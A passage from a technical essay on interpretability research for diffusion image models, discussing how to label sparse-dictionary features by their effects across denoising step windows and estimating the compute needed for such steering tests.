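Surkov and colleagues instead have a vision-language model write a caption from images in which the feature is increasingly active. Some captions in down.2.1 describe textures and settings, such as one for rustic or natural wooden surfaces. They also tested the captions by turning on each feature with an empty prompt. The resulting images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.19 to the captions, compared with 0.21 for the images in which the feature was most active and 0.12 for random images. This is good evidence that the captions describe effects as well as activity, but it comes from SDXL Turbo, whose runs have at most four steps. It doesn't show whether a caption also describes what the feature does in steps 0 to 5 of a 25-step SDXL run.

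An experimenter can make a second label from the intervention's effects. They generate pairs of images from the same noise and prompt, with and without the feature in a given step window, and ask people or a vision model to describe the difference without seeing the original label. If the description also fits new prompts, it is a label for the feature's effect in that window. Xu and colleagues cite research on language models that similarly distinguishes what activates a feature from what the feature does to the output. In that research, choosing features by their effects improved steering.

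A feature could then have the activity label "dog", the early-effect label "compact shape in this place" and the late-effect label "fur texture". These labels are compatible because each describes a different measurement.

### The cost of testing several windows

The main practical objection to all this is the compute required. Testing one feature and one random direction at each step separately, at two strengths and on 100 prompts, would take 20,000 edited runs of 50 steps each. Repeating this for every feature in a dictionary of 5,120 would be infeasible.

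Testing three windows takes much less compute. An experimenter could use steps 0 to 10, 20 to 30 and 40 to 50, which are equally long and so give equal doses at equal strength. With the same two strengths, two directions and 100 prompts, this requires 1,200 edited runs and 100 unedited ones.

The real cost is lower still. With a deterministic sampler, an edited run is identical to the unedited one until the window begins. The experimenter can save the latent at steps 20 and 40 and continue from there, so the three windows require 50, 30 and 10 new steps:

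$$400 \times (50+30+10) + 100 \times 50 = 41{,}000 \text{ steps}$$

That is as much computation as 820 full runs. With the same shortcut, testing each step separately would take 515,000 denoising steps, or 10,300 full runs. The results might not be clearer, because an edit at a single step has a tenth of the dose of a ten-step window, and its effect may be too weak to see.

Each additional feature needs less compute than the first because it can reuse the unedited runs and, if the sizes match, the random direction. It adds 18,000 denoising steps, equivalent to 360 full runs. Testing a whole dictionary this way would still take about 1.8 million runs, so the design only suits features that someone wants to make a causal claim about.

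Testing a few features in three step windows would add little to the size of existing studies. In SANA alone, Xu and colleagues evaluated 15 dictionaries with two search methods on 1,000 edits and three seeds, which makes 90,000 selected images, each the best from a range of strengths.

A hundred prompts are enough to detect a large difference in success rates, such as 80% against 35%, but distinguishing 35% from 25% with 80% power takes about 330 images in each window. It makes sense to start with 100 prompts and add more only where the result is close.

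The design also leaves steps 10 to 20 and 30 to 40 untested, so a feature that works only there would appear to do nothing. Steering once over the whole run would help catch this. If that changes the image but steering in each of the three windows does not, the experimenter can test the gaps. Testing the first gap takes another 16,000 steps and testing the second takes 8,000, which together cover the rest of the run.
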